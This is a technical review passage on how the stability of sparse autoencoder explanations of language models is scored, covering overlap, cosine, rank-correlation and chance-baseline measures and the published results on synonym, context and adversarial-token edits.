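None of the six scores uses the size of the importance values. Of the 25 interviewees, 24 considered those values incomparable across methods, because LIME outputs the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP outputs contributions that add up to a probability. This reason doesn't apply to stability tests on sparse autoencoders. A's activations of 9.0 and 8.8 come from the same encoder and are in the same units, so they can be compared directly.

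### Cosine similarity and shared activation mass

Cosine similarity treats the two codes as arrows and measures the angle between them:

cosine = Σ z z′ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖)

z and z′ are a latent's activations before and after the edit, the sum runs over all latents, and ‖z‖ is the length of the code, the square root of the sum of its squared activations. With an active budget of four, the code is 9.0, 6.0, 4.0 and 2.1 on latents A to D before the edit, and 8.8, 6.1 and 3.9 on A to C and 2.2 on E after it. The products add up to 79.2 + 36.6 + 15.6 = 131.4 and the lengths are 11.72 and 11.61, which gives a cosine of 0.97.

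A alone supplies 60% of that sum, and D and E supply nothing. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the most active latents, because a latent's weight grows with the square of its activation. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) measures how much meaning paraphrases preserve by averaging the cosine similarity between the codes of each text and its paraphrase. That average could stay high even if many weakly active latents were lost.

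Shared activation mass is the part of the original activation that lies on latents active both times:

shared mass = (Σ z over latents active on both inputs) / (Σ z over all latents)

In the example, shared mass is 19.0/21.1, or 90%. It weights each latent by its activation rather than by the activation squared, so losing D lowers it by 10% but lowers the cosine by only 3%. Shared mass does not reflect changes in the activation of a shared latent, so A would still count in full if its activation dropped from 9.0 to 2.3. It also uses the activations from only one of the two codes, although using the other code gives nearly the same figure here, 18.8/21.0. Li, in work on attribution graphs, uses a related measure that squares the activation changes instead of summing the total activation. By that kind of measure, D and E account for 99% of the difference between the two codes.

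These two scores can distinguish edits with the same top-k overlap. Suppose an edit silences A and changes nothing else, so that E enters the active set at 2.0. The overlap at k = 4 is 0.75, the same as when D dropped out, but the cosine is 0.62 instead of 0.97, and the shared mass is 57% instead of 90%.

None of the scores detects a uniform change in scale. If an edit halves every encoder score and the selection rule is TopK, the overlap, both rank correlations, the cosine and the shared mass all stay at 1. Researchers can detect the change only by comparing the activations themselves.

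### When two scores point opposite ways

Overlap and shared mass can rank two edits in opposite orders. For example, suppose an input has four active latents, with activations of 9.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. One edit replaces the strongest latent, and another replaces the two weakest. The first edit looks milder by overlap at k = 4 (0.75 versus 0.50), but the second looks milder by shared mass (93% versus 12%).

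Cosine and rank correlation can disagree sharply. If five latents go from 10, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the cosine is 0.999, but rho is 0 and tau is −0.2. Cosine can also be the lower score. If four latents go from 10, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 to 2.2, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, their order doesn't change, so overlap, rho and tau are all 1, and so is the shared mass. Only the cosine, at 0.78, reflects the strongest latent's loss of more than three quarters of its activation.

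Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrate a similar conflict with two pairs of explanations. In one pair, Pearson's correlation is −0.83 and Spearman's is 1.00, because the scores match in magnitude but not in sign. In the other, Pearson's is 1 to machine precision, but small differences between close scores change the ranks. They therefore included both correlations in their objective for training networks so that different explanation methods would agree.

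The conflict matters when one score is used in place of another. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) average a saliency map over random points near the image. They then prove a lower limit on the cosine between the averaged maps before and after any change to the image up to a given size. They chose cosine as the best available substitute for Kendall's tau, which is not differentiable. But a lower limit on the cosine does not guarantee the same limit for tau, as the five-latent case with a cosine of 0.999 shows.

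They attacked the maps of four networks, with and without the averaging, for two saliency methods. In seven of the eight comparisons, the averaging moved top-k overlap and tau in the same direction. In the eighth, for integrated gradients on a network trained to have robust maps, overlap rose from 0.840 to 0.846 while tau fell from 0.784 to 0.761. The differences are small, but someone choosing between the two maps would pick the averaged one based on overlap and the other based on tau.

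### The same name for different formulas

A score's name is often not enough to identify its formula. The table applies the formulas from several papers to the eight latents, with an active budget of four where a formula needs an active set. The only new source in the table is *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), which tests the stability of rankings that describe a whole model.

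| Name in the paper | Source | What the formula gives | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept overlap ratio | Li and colleagues | Top-k overlap, with k set to the number of active latents on the target input | 0.75 |
| Overlap | *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* | Jaccard similarity of the active sets | 0.60 |
| Kendall's tau distance | *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* | Number of reversed pairs | 2 |
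| Kendall's tau | Burger and colleagues | Share of positions with the same item, once turned into a similarity | 0.63 |
| Spearman's footrule | Burger and colleagues | Sum of rank differences, turned into a similarity | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation | *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* | 1 − max(0, ρ), here over all eight latents | 0.07 |

The last row is the easiest to misread because a high value means the explanation is unstable. On film reviews classified by DistilBERT, the paper's "rank correlation" was 0.34 when LIME ran again on the unedited text and 0.65 after the attack. If these were ordinary correlations, they would mean the attack had made the explanations more stable. For the shortest texts, the paper compares only the top two words. Rho for two words can only be 1 or −1, so the score is either 0 or 1 whenever both words stay in the list.

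For two lists of equal length, Burger and colleagues' position-counting "Kendall's tau" equals Krishna and colleagues' rank agreement computed over the whole list.

In Li and colleagues' concept overlap ratio, k varies from pair to pair. If one text activates 50 latents and the other 80, k is 50 or 80, depending on which text is the target. Shu and colleagues set k to half the number of active latents. Both measures fit the top-k overlap formula, but averaging either one over many inputs mixes different values of k.

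Smaller discrepancies come from wording and misprints. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) describes sign agreement as the fraction of the common top features that have the same sign. Taken literally, this divides by the number of shared features rather than by k, which would give 1.0 instead of 0.75 in the example at k = 4. The paper refers to Krishna and colleagues for its definitions, so the wording may be loose. Schwarzschild and colleagues print a formula for Spearman's correlation that subtracts the mean rank in the numerator but not in the denominator. It would give two identical rankings of eight latents a score of 0.21. They report a value of 1.00, which indicates that they computed the standard coefficient.

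Other papers use the standard formulas but compare different things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), "overlap" is the share of latents that have a counterpart in an autoencoder trained from another random starting point. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) computes Jaccard similarity between two latents from different language models, using the sets of tokens, out of ten million, on which each latent is active. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the cosine between decoder directions, which do not depend on the input. Bolik and colleagues also use Spearman's correlation, but they rank members of a category, such as robin and penguin among birds. One ranking is by how typical people find each member, and the other is by how similar its active set is to the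 category's.

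## What have the scores found on sparse autoencoders?

Almost every published result on the stability of sparse autoencoder explanations comes from an overlap score. Swapping one word for a similar one removes between an eighth and a third of the latents from the top-k list, and adding text before a phrase removes about half. A single token chosen by a search algorithm to disrupt the list removes 70% to 80%. The list could change because the autoencoder is fragile, because the language model's activations changed, or because the edited text means something else, and overlap scores alone can't distinguish these causes.

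### One token chosen to do damage

Li and colleagues applied top-k overlap to latents in a paper published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, calling it the "concept overlap ratio". They set k to the number of latents active on an unrelated second text, the target. They tested Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) with JumpReLU autoencoders and Llama 3 8B with a TopK autoencoder. The autoencoders had between 16,000 and 131,000 latents.

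The texts came from four datasets: harmful requests, business headlines, positive film reviews and sentences about art. The matching targets were, in order, harmless questions, sports headlines, negative reviews and sentences about science. Each combination of dataset and autoencoder had 200 pairs of a text and a target. Only pairs that started with an overlap below 30%, or below 35% for the smaller Gemma model, were kept.

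The search for a damaging token runs once for each position in the text and once for a token added at the end. The reported score is the mean over these runs, so it describes the worst token found at an average position. Every list comes from the last token of the fixed prompt that the researchers append to the text.

In the main case, harmful requests on Gemma 2 9B, changing one token cut the overlap with the original text to about 20–30%, roughly the overlap that unrelated pairs had before any change. When the search instead tried to match the target's latents, the overlap with the target nearly doubled. In one example, replacing "sales" with "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August" raised the overlap with a headline about the runner El Guerrouj from 27.1% to 61.3%. The other models and datasets showed similar trends. The researchers had a single GPU and expect that a longer search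 would have a stronger effect, so the overlap with the original text could fall below 20–30%.

They also tried to switch individual latents on or off, choosing five per text. They succeeded with over 60% of the chosen latents, and with about 90% when trying to switch them off. The attack consistently failed only on the latents with the lowest activations, probably because many of those are dead, meaning no input activates them.

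The most convincing single case involves a latent that activates on words such as "hurled" and "fled". Li and colleagues took a sentence in which a man hurls a radio and replaced the earlier word "several" with "Mesozoic". The latent stopped activating on "hurled", although that word was unchanged.

Other examples are less convincing, because the edit changes what the text is about. The overlap for "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" fell to 23.8% when "UITableView", a term from iPhone programming, replaced "Depot". The new headline no longer names the company, and a good explanation of it should differ from the old one. Li and colleagues handle this with an assumption:

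L₁ × (token edits) ≤ change in meaning ≤ L₂ × (token edits)

L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. Nobody has measured them, and if L₂ is large, changing one token may change the meaning a lot. The left-hand side looks wrong for paraphrases, which can change most of the tokens but hardly any of the meaning.

The experiment also lacks a control to show how much of the damage comes from the search itself. The earlier studies of saliency maps and text explanations used random noise or random word swaps for this. Li and colleagues do not report how a random out-of-place token changes the list, and their nearest comparison is with synonyms.

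### One synonym

Replacing one word with a synonym left these average overlaps:

| Model | Latents in the autoencoder | Overlap after one synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

These figures matter more for everyday use than the targeted attack does, since writers choose between synonyms all the time. At its best, the attack used one odd token to bring a text's overlap in latents with an unrelated text to within about 15 percentage points of the overlap between the original and a copy with a synonym swapped in.

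Yet the synonyms did not switch any of the individually tested latents on or off, even though the TopK autoencoder's overlap of 66% means that about a third of its active latents turned off. The researchers tested only the five most active latents on the text for switching off, and the five least active for switching on. The five most active all stayed on, so the latents that turned off were ranked lower, where activations are closer to the cutoff.

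### Edits that leave the phrase alone

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* has the broadest measurements of how harmless edits to a prompt change the active set. It covers 27 public autoencoders with ReLU or JumpReLU, but none with TopK, on eight language models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 prompts of 5 to 30 words, then made 15 variants of each prompt for each of six kinds of edit. Every variant kept one phrase of the original intact, and the researchers compared the active sets at the last token of that phrase. The examples in the table are edits to a sentence that begins "Maya bought two tickets".

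| Edit | Example | Jaccard similarity | Original latents still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar word | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.776 | 87% |
| Punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.692 | 81% |
| Instruction in front | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.394 | 55% |
| Irrelevant sentence in front | A remark about an office window | 0.383 | 53% |
| Format label in front | "Prompt:" | 0.381 | 52% |
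| Distracting note in front | An instruction to ignore a note about bicycles | 0.361 | 51% |

The last column is the one to compare with top-k overlap. After a word was changed, 87% of the latents stayed active here, compared with 66–73% in the synonym test. Part of the gap may come from where the researchers read the latents. A language model computes a token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so an edit after the phrase cannot change the phrase's activations. In the published examples, added text always comes before the phrase, but a comma or a changed word could come after it and leave the set of active latents unchanged. Li and colleagues read the latents at the last token of the prompt, which comes after every edit.

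A low overlap after added context reflects, at least partly, a consistent response to that context. The researchers picked out latents that moved in the same direction under at least four of five kinds of variation on an edit, then tested them on new variants. These latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for latents drawn at random from the same pool of candidates.

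Smaller studies found losses of similar size. Bolik and colleagues put up to five compatible adjectives in front of a noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents switched off. The share rose with each adjective and was often higher in deeper layers. In a toy model with known concepts, sufficiently wide autoencoders kept the old latents and added new ones, so the losses are not inherent to the method. Huang and colleagues report that rarely active latents in a TopK autoencoder stayed on for 69% of paraphrases.

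### Is the autoencoder fragile, or the model underneath?

Li and colleagues argue that the problem lies with the autoencoder, because their attacks barely affect the language model's activations. They tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that make a yes-or-no prediction from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. They trained one probe per model and dataset, for example to recognise a business headline, and each was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then ran each probe on 600 attacked texts and counted how many more it missed than before the attack.

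The largest increase was 4.5 percentage points, for film reviews on the smaller Gemma model. The increase was zero for Llama 3 8B on three of the four datasets. The model's own continuations of the fixed prompt, "The previous sentence is about", rarely mentioned the inserted token.

This shows that the broad topic survived. One strange token did not wreck the model's representation of the text, and the list of latents changed far more than the topic did. But the check does not show that the activation vector stayed put. Both lists come from the same fixed encoder, so if the vector had not moved, the list could not have changed. Call the movement Δ, the probe's weights w, and a latent's row of encoder weights e. Then

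change in the probe's output = w · Δ

change in the latent's encoder score = e · Δ

If Δ is at right angles to w, the probe's output does not change, no matter how large Δ is or how many latents it moves. The activation vector in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and the probe measures movement along only one direction.

The probes also detect much broader categories than most latents do. "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views" is still recognisable as a business headline, so a probe for business news should still classify it as one, while a latent for office supplies could reasonably stop activating. Every attacked text also belonged to the class its probe was meant to detect, so if the attack had pushed a probe towards classifying every text as positive, the probe would have seemed perfectly stable.

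*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* comes close to a fairer comparison, which would give the latents the same test as the activation vector. On two of the models, the researchers trained linear classifiers to detect harmful requests from the latents alone, then applied the six kinds of edit. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. It was 0.941 and 0.919 on the original prompts and fell by at most 0.015 under any edit. On the first set of prompts, the same kinds of edit had switched off up to half of the active latents. So the latents can also preserve a broad concept while the set of active ones changes, and the concept's survival in the activation vector does not show that the autoencoder in particular is fragile.

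Between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifiers' individual decisions flipped, depending on the model and the edit. On Llama 3.1 8B, the punctuation edit flipped 7.1% of decisions and the format-label edit flipped 6.9%, although the punctuation edit changes the active set much less on average. How often a decision flips also depends on how close it was before the edit and on whether the changed latents have much weight in the classifier.

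Some evidence suggests that the language model itself causes a phrase's latents to change when text is added. In Pythia-70M, the researchers blocked the phrase's tokens from drawing on the added text, and the changes in the latents that responded most consistently shrank to between 5% and 10% of their original size. The latents had changed because the model carried information from the added text into the phrase's activations. An autoencoder that didn't reflect this would describe the model less accurately.

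Bolik and colleagues found something similar with single words. Word similarity measured by shared latents tracked the similarity of the model's activation vectors more closely than it tracked human judgement. They also ran the autoencoder on earlier layers to look for latents that a noun had lost. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier. A list of latents from one layer can therefore leave out concepts that the model represented before it.

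Li and colleagues also tested edits found on one language model on a second model, where they still reduced the overlap, but by less. An edit that works on two models with separately trained autoencoders cannot depend entirely on the quirks of one encoder. It may exploit a weakness that both share, or it may change the meaning of the text.

The autoencoder may still be a source of the instability. To separate its effect from that of the change in the activation vector, a study would have to report both how far the vector moved and how much of the top-k list changed, then compare the result with ordinary movements of the same size. Li and colleagues say their findings are not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and they hope later methods can separate reliable latents from noise.

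### Why one change can move many latents

The proposed cause is superposition, the name for packing more concepts into the activation vector than it has dimensions. A measurement along one concept's direction then picks up a little of the others. If a_j is the amount of concept j in the vector and all directions have length one, the measurement is

a_j + Σ a_i cos θ_ij

where the sum runs over all other concepts i, and θ_ij is the angle between the two directions. A single concept that grows by 2.0 raises the score of every latent at a cosine of 0.05 to it by 0.1. That is enough to swap latents whose scores are less than 0.1 apart.

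The formula also suggests why edits found by search do so much more damage than synonym swaps. Suppose an edit changes 100 concepts by 0.1 each, and each concept has a cosine of 0.05 to some latent. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the latent's score typically moves by about 0.05. If a search finds an edit whose contributions all have the same sign, the score moves by 0.5.

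Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition explains adversarial examples, using small networks that represent 100 concepts with 20 numbers. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed its activations. The activations of versions trained to resist attacks were easier to reconstruct.

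Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best possible attack from the angles between directions. In their small networks, the attacks found by search pointed almost the same way as the calculated one, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

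Both studies measured errors in a network's output, and neither compared lists of latents before and after an edit. Bolik and colleagues come closest to checking this for lists, and they doubt that interference between directions can explain losses as large and as structured as the ones they found. They also considered absorption, in which a specific latent, such as one for "yellow shovel", activates in place of the general latent for "shovel". But autoencoders designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern of losses. Superposition plausibly explains part of the effect of attacks, but it is a less complete explanation for the effect of harmless edits.

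### Rank correlation is almost absent

Very few studies have used Spearman's correlation on latents, and even fewer have used Kendall's. No published study appears to correlate the rankings of one autoencoder's latents before and after an edit to the input. Studies that use Spearman's correlation usually compare other quantities. For example, *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* uses it to check that stronger edits produce larger changes in the latents, and reports a median correlation of 0.95 for punctuation and 0.50 for format labels.

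The nearest exception is *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. It ranks latents by how strongly they respond around key moments of a task, averaged over many recorded attempts. The researchers tested the ranking by resampling the attempts 1,000 times and recomputing it each time. They did not edit any inputs, so the test measures sampling noise.

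For the part of one model that produces the arm's movements, the median Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.951, but typically only two of the original top three latents stayed there. In the other two places tested, the correlation was at least 0.989 and all the top latents usually stayed.

The two scores diverged more when the researchers trained new autoencoders from different random starting points and matched latents by their decoder directions. The median correlation between rankings was still about 0.9, but at most two of the top five latents matched. In the movement part of the model, switching off top-ranked latents one at a time still cut the robot's success rate by 67 to 89 percentage points on average, whichever autoencoder the latents came from.

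## What score would two unrelated inputs get?

A top-k overlap of 0.7 is hard to judge without knowing what two unrelated inputs would get. In Sinha and colleagues' test on sentences, an overlap of 0.60 was weak evidence of agreement because chance alone would have given 0.50. Lists drawn at random from an autoencoder's thousands of latents would barely overlap, but the lists that unrelated real texts produce overlap enough to matter.

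### Random lists share almost nothing

Suppose that someone draws two lists of k latents at random from an autoencoder with m latents. Each latent on one list has a probability of k/m of being on the other, so the lists share on average

k × k/m = k²/m

latents. With k = 32 and m = 16,384, that is 0.06 latents. About 94 in 100 such pairs share none at all, and the expected overlap, k/m, is 0.002.

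Kuncheva's consistency index corrects an overlap for this kind of chance. It comes from feature selection, where researchers pick the most informative variables in a dataset, such as genes, and check whether a slightly different sample yields the same ones. Colombelli, Kowalski and Recamonde-Mendoza (2021), in *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery*, give a formula that, with s for the number of shared items, reads

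(s × m − k²) / (k(m − k))

Dividing the top and bottom by k × m gives

(overlap − k/m) / (1 − k/m)

Identical lists still score 1, and random lists now average 0 whatever their length. With plain overlap, the average for random lists depends on their length. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, consider a constant value for random lists desirable in any stability score.

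Correcting for uniform chance matters when there are few items to choose from. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell's illustration uses ten features and lists of four. Two random lists of that size share 1.6 features on average, and the correction lowers an overlap of 0.75 to an index of 0.58. With 16,384 latents and k = 32, it lowers the same overlap only to 0.7495.

Colombelli and colleagues also repeat Kuncheva's suggestion that an index above 0.5 indicates high stability. By that rule, all of Li and colleagues' synonym results, which range from 66% to 73%, would count as highly stable. But the index assumes that every item is equally likely to appear on an unrelated list, which isn't true of latents.

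### Unrelated texts share far more

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* measured the overlap between unrelated texts by pairing each of 300 sentences with one of similar length on another subject. Across the layers of Gemma 3 27B, the active latents for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.13. The autoencoders had 16,384 latents, and about 22 were active per text at the one layer with a published count. Two random sets of 22 latents would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.0007 on average, nearly 200 times lower.

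Two sentences that differ in language, alphabet and subject had a Jaccard similarity of 0.13, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.23, or five latents out of 22. Two unrelated English sentences probably share more. Their similarity would be the natural baseline for the paper's English paraphrases, which had a Jaccard similarity of 0.63, but the paper compares the paraphrases with the maximum of 1.0 instead.

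Li and colleagues limited the starting overlap of their text pairs to 0.30 or 0.35. These limits also suggest a high baseline, because the two texts in each pair started with unrelated subjects. The researchers remark that smaller models and their autoencoders can't distinguish unrelated inputs well. The limits are not averages, and the paper gives no figures for the rejected pairs, so the average over all unrelated pairs could be above or below 0.30. Starting overlaps were also lower in deeper layers, so a baseline measured at one layer doesn't apply to another.

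Circuits show a similar gap between random and real baselines. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, random sets of connections overlapped by 0.7–5%, while the circuits for different grading tasks overlapped by 24–49%. In the paper's weakest result, renaming the prompt's field labels left one model's 50 strongest connections on one task matching the original ones only about as well as the circuits for two different tasks match each other. That overlap would still look substantial compared with the random baseline.

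### Some latents are active on almost everything

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which latent i is active. Two inputs chosen independently both activate it with probability pᵢ², so the expected number of shared latents is

Σ pᵢ²

If all latents are equally common, each pᵢ is k/m and the sum is k²/m, as before. Any other set of frequencies with the same average number of active latents gives a larger sum. The random-list baseline is therefore the lowest expected overlap that two independently chosen inputs could have.

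A few very common latents can greatly raise the expected overlap between unrelated inputs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes latents that recur in different autoencoders for GPT-2 small. The most common ones are active on about 40%, 35%, 30% and 20% of tokens. Squaring and adding these rates gives 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.41 expected shared latents from these four alone, more than six times the total from all 16,384 latents under the uniform assumption. Huang and colleagues found 24 latents in one of their autoencoders that were active on at least half of a set of one million activation vectors. These contribute at least 24 × 0.25 = 6 expected shared latents, whereas random lists of 128 latents, the number active in that autoencoder, would share 1.3.

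Many of these latents respond to a token's position, which stability tests tend to hold fixed. Of the four in GPT-2 small, one becomes more active towards the end of the text, another towards the start, and a third is strongest on the first token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies latents that track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. The sentence and paragraph latents are prominent before layer 10, while the whole-text latents occur throughout the model. Two prompts of the same length, read at the last token, will tend to share such latents even if their subjects are unrelated.

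A fixed prompt format has the same effect. Li and colleagues append the same instruction to every input and read each list at the end of that instruction, so any two of their inputs share the last token and the words just before it. If 32 latents are active per prompt, twelve latents that are each active on 90% of prompts would alone give unrelated prompts an overlap of 0.30.

Bolik and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out the tokens of their template, "This is a …", and comparing only the latents of the inserted words. This removes latents that only the template's tokens activate, but not all of the template's influence, because the model computes the inserted word's activations partly from the words before it.

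### Rescaling against a realistic baseline

Kuncheva's formula also works with a measured baseline. Suppose that a share g of the original latents stay on the list because the two texts have something specific in common, and that the rest stay only as often as they would for an unrelated text, at a rate b. Then

overlap = g + (1 − g) × b

g = (overlap − b) / (1 − b)

With b = 0.30, an overlap of 0.75 becomes 0.45/0.70 = 0.64. It would become 0.69 with a baseline of 0.20 and 0.58 with a baseline of 0.40. If 0.30 is roughly right for Llama 3 8B, its synonym score of 66% becomes 0.52, so changing one word leaves about half of the possible overlap above the baseline. The 20–30% overlap that remained after Li and colleagues' attacks becomes zero or slightly negative.

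Jaccard similarities need to be converted to overlaps before rescaling, because the rescaling is based on shares of a list. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, the English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had a Jaccard similarity of 0.39, against the baseline of 0.13. Rescaling these numbers directly gives 0.30, whereas converting them to overlaps of 0.56 and 0.23 first gives 0.43.

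Huang and colleagues measured such a baseline for rare latents, those active on between 0.5% and 5% of activation vectors. Of the rare latents active on a text, 69.0% were also active on a paraphrase of it, and 45.2% were active on a paraphrase of a different text. Most of the overlap between a text and its paraphrase would therefore be expected without any shared meaning. The rescaled score is (0.690 − 0.452)/(1 − 0.452) = 0.43.

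Surprisingly, latents this rare were active on 45% of unrelated paraphrases, probably because Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activation vectors over its tokens before applying the autoencoder. Averages over many tokens resemble one another more than single-token vectors do, so they activate more of the same latents. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* also compared averaging with using only the last token's vector, and only the last-token vectors cleanly separated related texts from the baselines.

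The mismatched paraphrases also help to judge a training method that Huang and colleagues designed to keep latents active across paraphrases. The method raised the share of latents that stayed active on a true paraphrase from 0.690 to 0.755, but it also raised the share that stayed active on a mismatched one, from 0.452 to 0.507. The gap between the two hardly changed (0.238 before, 0.248 after), although the rescaled score rose from 0.43 to 0.50. The mismatched rates have standard errors of 0.028 and 0.017, so their increase is uncertain. Still, part of the improvement may come from latents that are now active on more texts in general.

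### Which baseline answers which question

| Baseline | How to obtain it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random lists | Draw k latents with equal probability | Do the lists agree more than arbitrary latent numbers would? |
| Frequency-matched lists | Draw each latent as often as it is active on ordinary text | Do they agree more than their common latents alone would explain? |
| Unrelated inputs | Compare texts on different subjects with the same format, length and token position | Do they agree because of what these particular texts contain? |
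| Random noise of equal size | Move the activation vector as far as the edit did, in a random direction | Does this edit disturb the list more than an arbitrary movement of that size? |

Random lists are a very weak baseline for comparing two inputs, but a random baseline can be informative for comparing two autoencoders. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares autoencoders trained from different random starting points and reports every stability score next to the score that random dictionaries of latents would get. In short training runs, the reconstruction error could appear to have settled while the similarity of the decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the random value.

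Frequency-matched lists and unrelated inputs have the same average overlap, Σ pᵢ², if the frequencies come from the test prompts themselves. This holds even if some latents tend to occur together. If the frequencies come from ordinary text, the difference between the two baselines shows how much the test prompts' shared format and position add to the overlap. For most claims about stable explanations, unrelated inputs in the same format are the most useful baseline, because people usually read an explanation as a description of one particular text.

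Adding random noise of the same size as an edit's effect tests how fragile an explanation is, but it doesn't show how much overlap comes from shared content. The noise is also easy to make too mild. In a space of d dimensions, a random movement typically changes a latent's encoder score by only 1/√d as much as a movement of the same length along that latent's encoder direction. For Llama 3 8B, with 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64. An edit that adds or removes a concept moves the activation vector in a far less random direction. A tougher comparison would replace the noise with the difference between the activation vectors of two ordinary texts, shrunk to the length of the edit's effect.

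### Zero is not a neutral rank correlation

The Spearman correlation between two random rankings is zero on average, so the average seems to need no correction for chance. Individual values vary a lot when the lists are short. Their standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of latents ranked. For ten latents this is 0.33, so two unrelated inputs could easily get a correlation of 0.3.

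The average rank correlation between unrelated inputs also may not be zero. Each latent has a usual encoder score, which depends partly on its fixed offset, and each input raises or lowers that score. If the usual scores vary as much between latents as the input-specific changes do, and both are normally distributed, two unrelated inputs would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.48 over all encoder scores. As with overlap, the baseline has to be measured on real pairs of inputs.

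Noise can lower a rank correlation, so a low score may reveal little about the model. Binder, Weber and colleagues showed this for a common test of saliency maps in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). The test replaces the learned weights in a network's upper layers with random ones and compares the maps before and after. A good method should produce a different map, so low similarity counts as a success. But Spearman's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the covariance cannot be negative, the lowest possible correlation is zero, which a method that outputs pure noise achieves.

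In their experiments, gradient maps, which tend to be noisy, did better on this test than the guided backpropagation method. Guided backpropagation did better when they blurred the regions each map marked as important and measured how far the network's prediction fell. They point out that randomizing some layers can leave much of the network's behaviour intact, for instance because connections that skip those layers still carry the same information. A faithful map should then stay partly the same, so a score of zero would be wrong.

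Noise lowers the similarity between explanations, which counts against a method in a stability test but in its favor in a randomization test. If half the variance in each set of attributions is independent noise, two explanations with the same underlying values will correlate at only about 0.5. Attributions can contain such noise if the gradient changes erratically between nearly identical inputs. Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to check whether randomization changed the explanation, not to rank the methods that pass.

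## How much does the score depend on k?

The same edit can give a perfect overlap at one k and a lower one at the next. For the eight latents A to H, the overlap was 1.0 at k = 3, 0.75 at k = 4 and 1.0 again at k = 6. Overlap falls only when latents enter or leave the top k. At k = 3, the cutoff fell between C and D, whose scores were 1.9 apart, too far for the edit to swap them because it moved no score by more than 0.2. At k = 4, the cutoff fell between D and E, whose scores were 0.1 apart, close enough that the edit could swap them.

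### Estimating the number of crossings

In a full-sized autoencoder, many latents can lie close to the line, which makes it possible to estimate how many will cross. The following estimate is this report's own. Suppose that an edit moves each encoder score independently by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation s, and that there are d latents per unit of score near the line. A latent that starts a distance u above the line ends up below it with probability Φ(−u/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding this up over all distances gives

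latents that leave = d × ∫ Φ(−u/s) du = d × s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 × d × s

with the integral running from zero to infinity. About as many latents rise from below, so the line itself hardly moves, and

overlap ≈ 1 − 0.4 × d × s / k

With s = 0.2 and three made-up densities:

| k | Latents per unit of score (d) | Latents that leave | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 32 | 40 | 3.2 | 0.90 |
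| 128 | 400 | 32 | 0.75 |

Individual scores are equally stable in all three rows. The overlap falls only because more scores lie close to the cutoff at k = 128.

For a given s, the overlap depends on d/k, the density at the line divided by the number of latents above it. How this ratio changes with k depends on how the high scores thin out:

- If they thin out exponentially, so that the number of latents above a score t is proportional to e^(−λt), then d/k equals λ everywhere and the overlap is the same at every k.
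- If the tail is heavier, with the number above t proportional to t^(−α), then d/k equals α/t. It grows as the line moves down to lower scores, so the overlap falls with k. The three rows of the table fit this pattern with α at about 1.5 and the line at scores of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5.
- If the tail is lighter, as in a normal distribution, d/k is largest at the very top and the overlap rises with k.

For the exponential tail and a large number of latents, the exact overlap is 2Φ(−λs/2). The approximation is still good when a quarter of the list changes, giving 0.75 where the exact value is 0.755.

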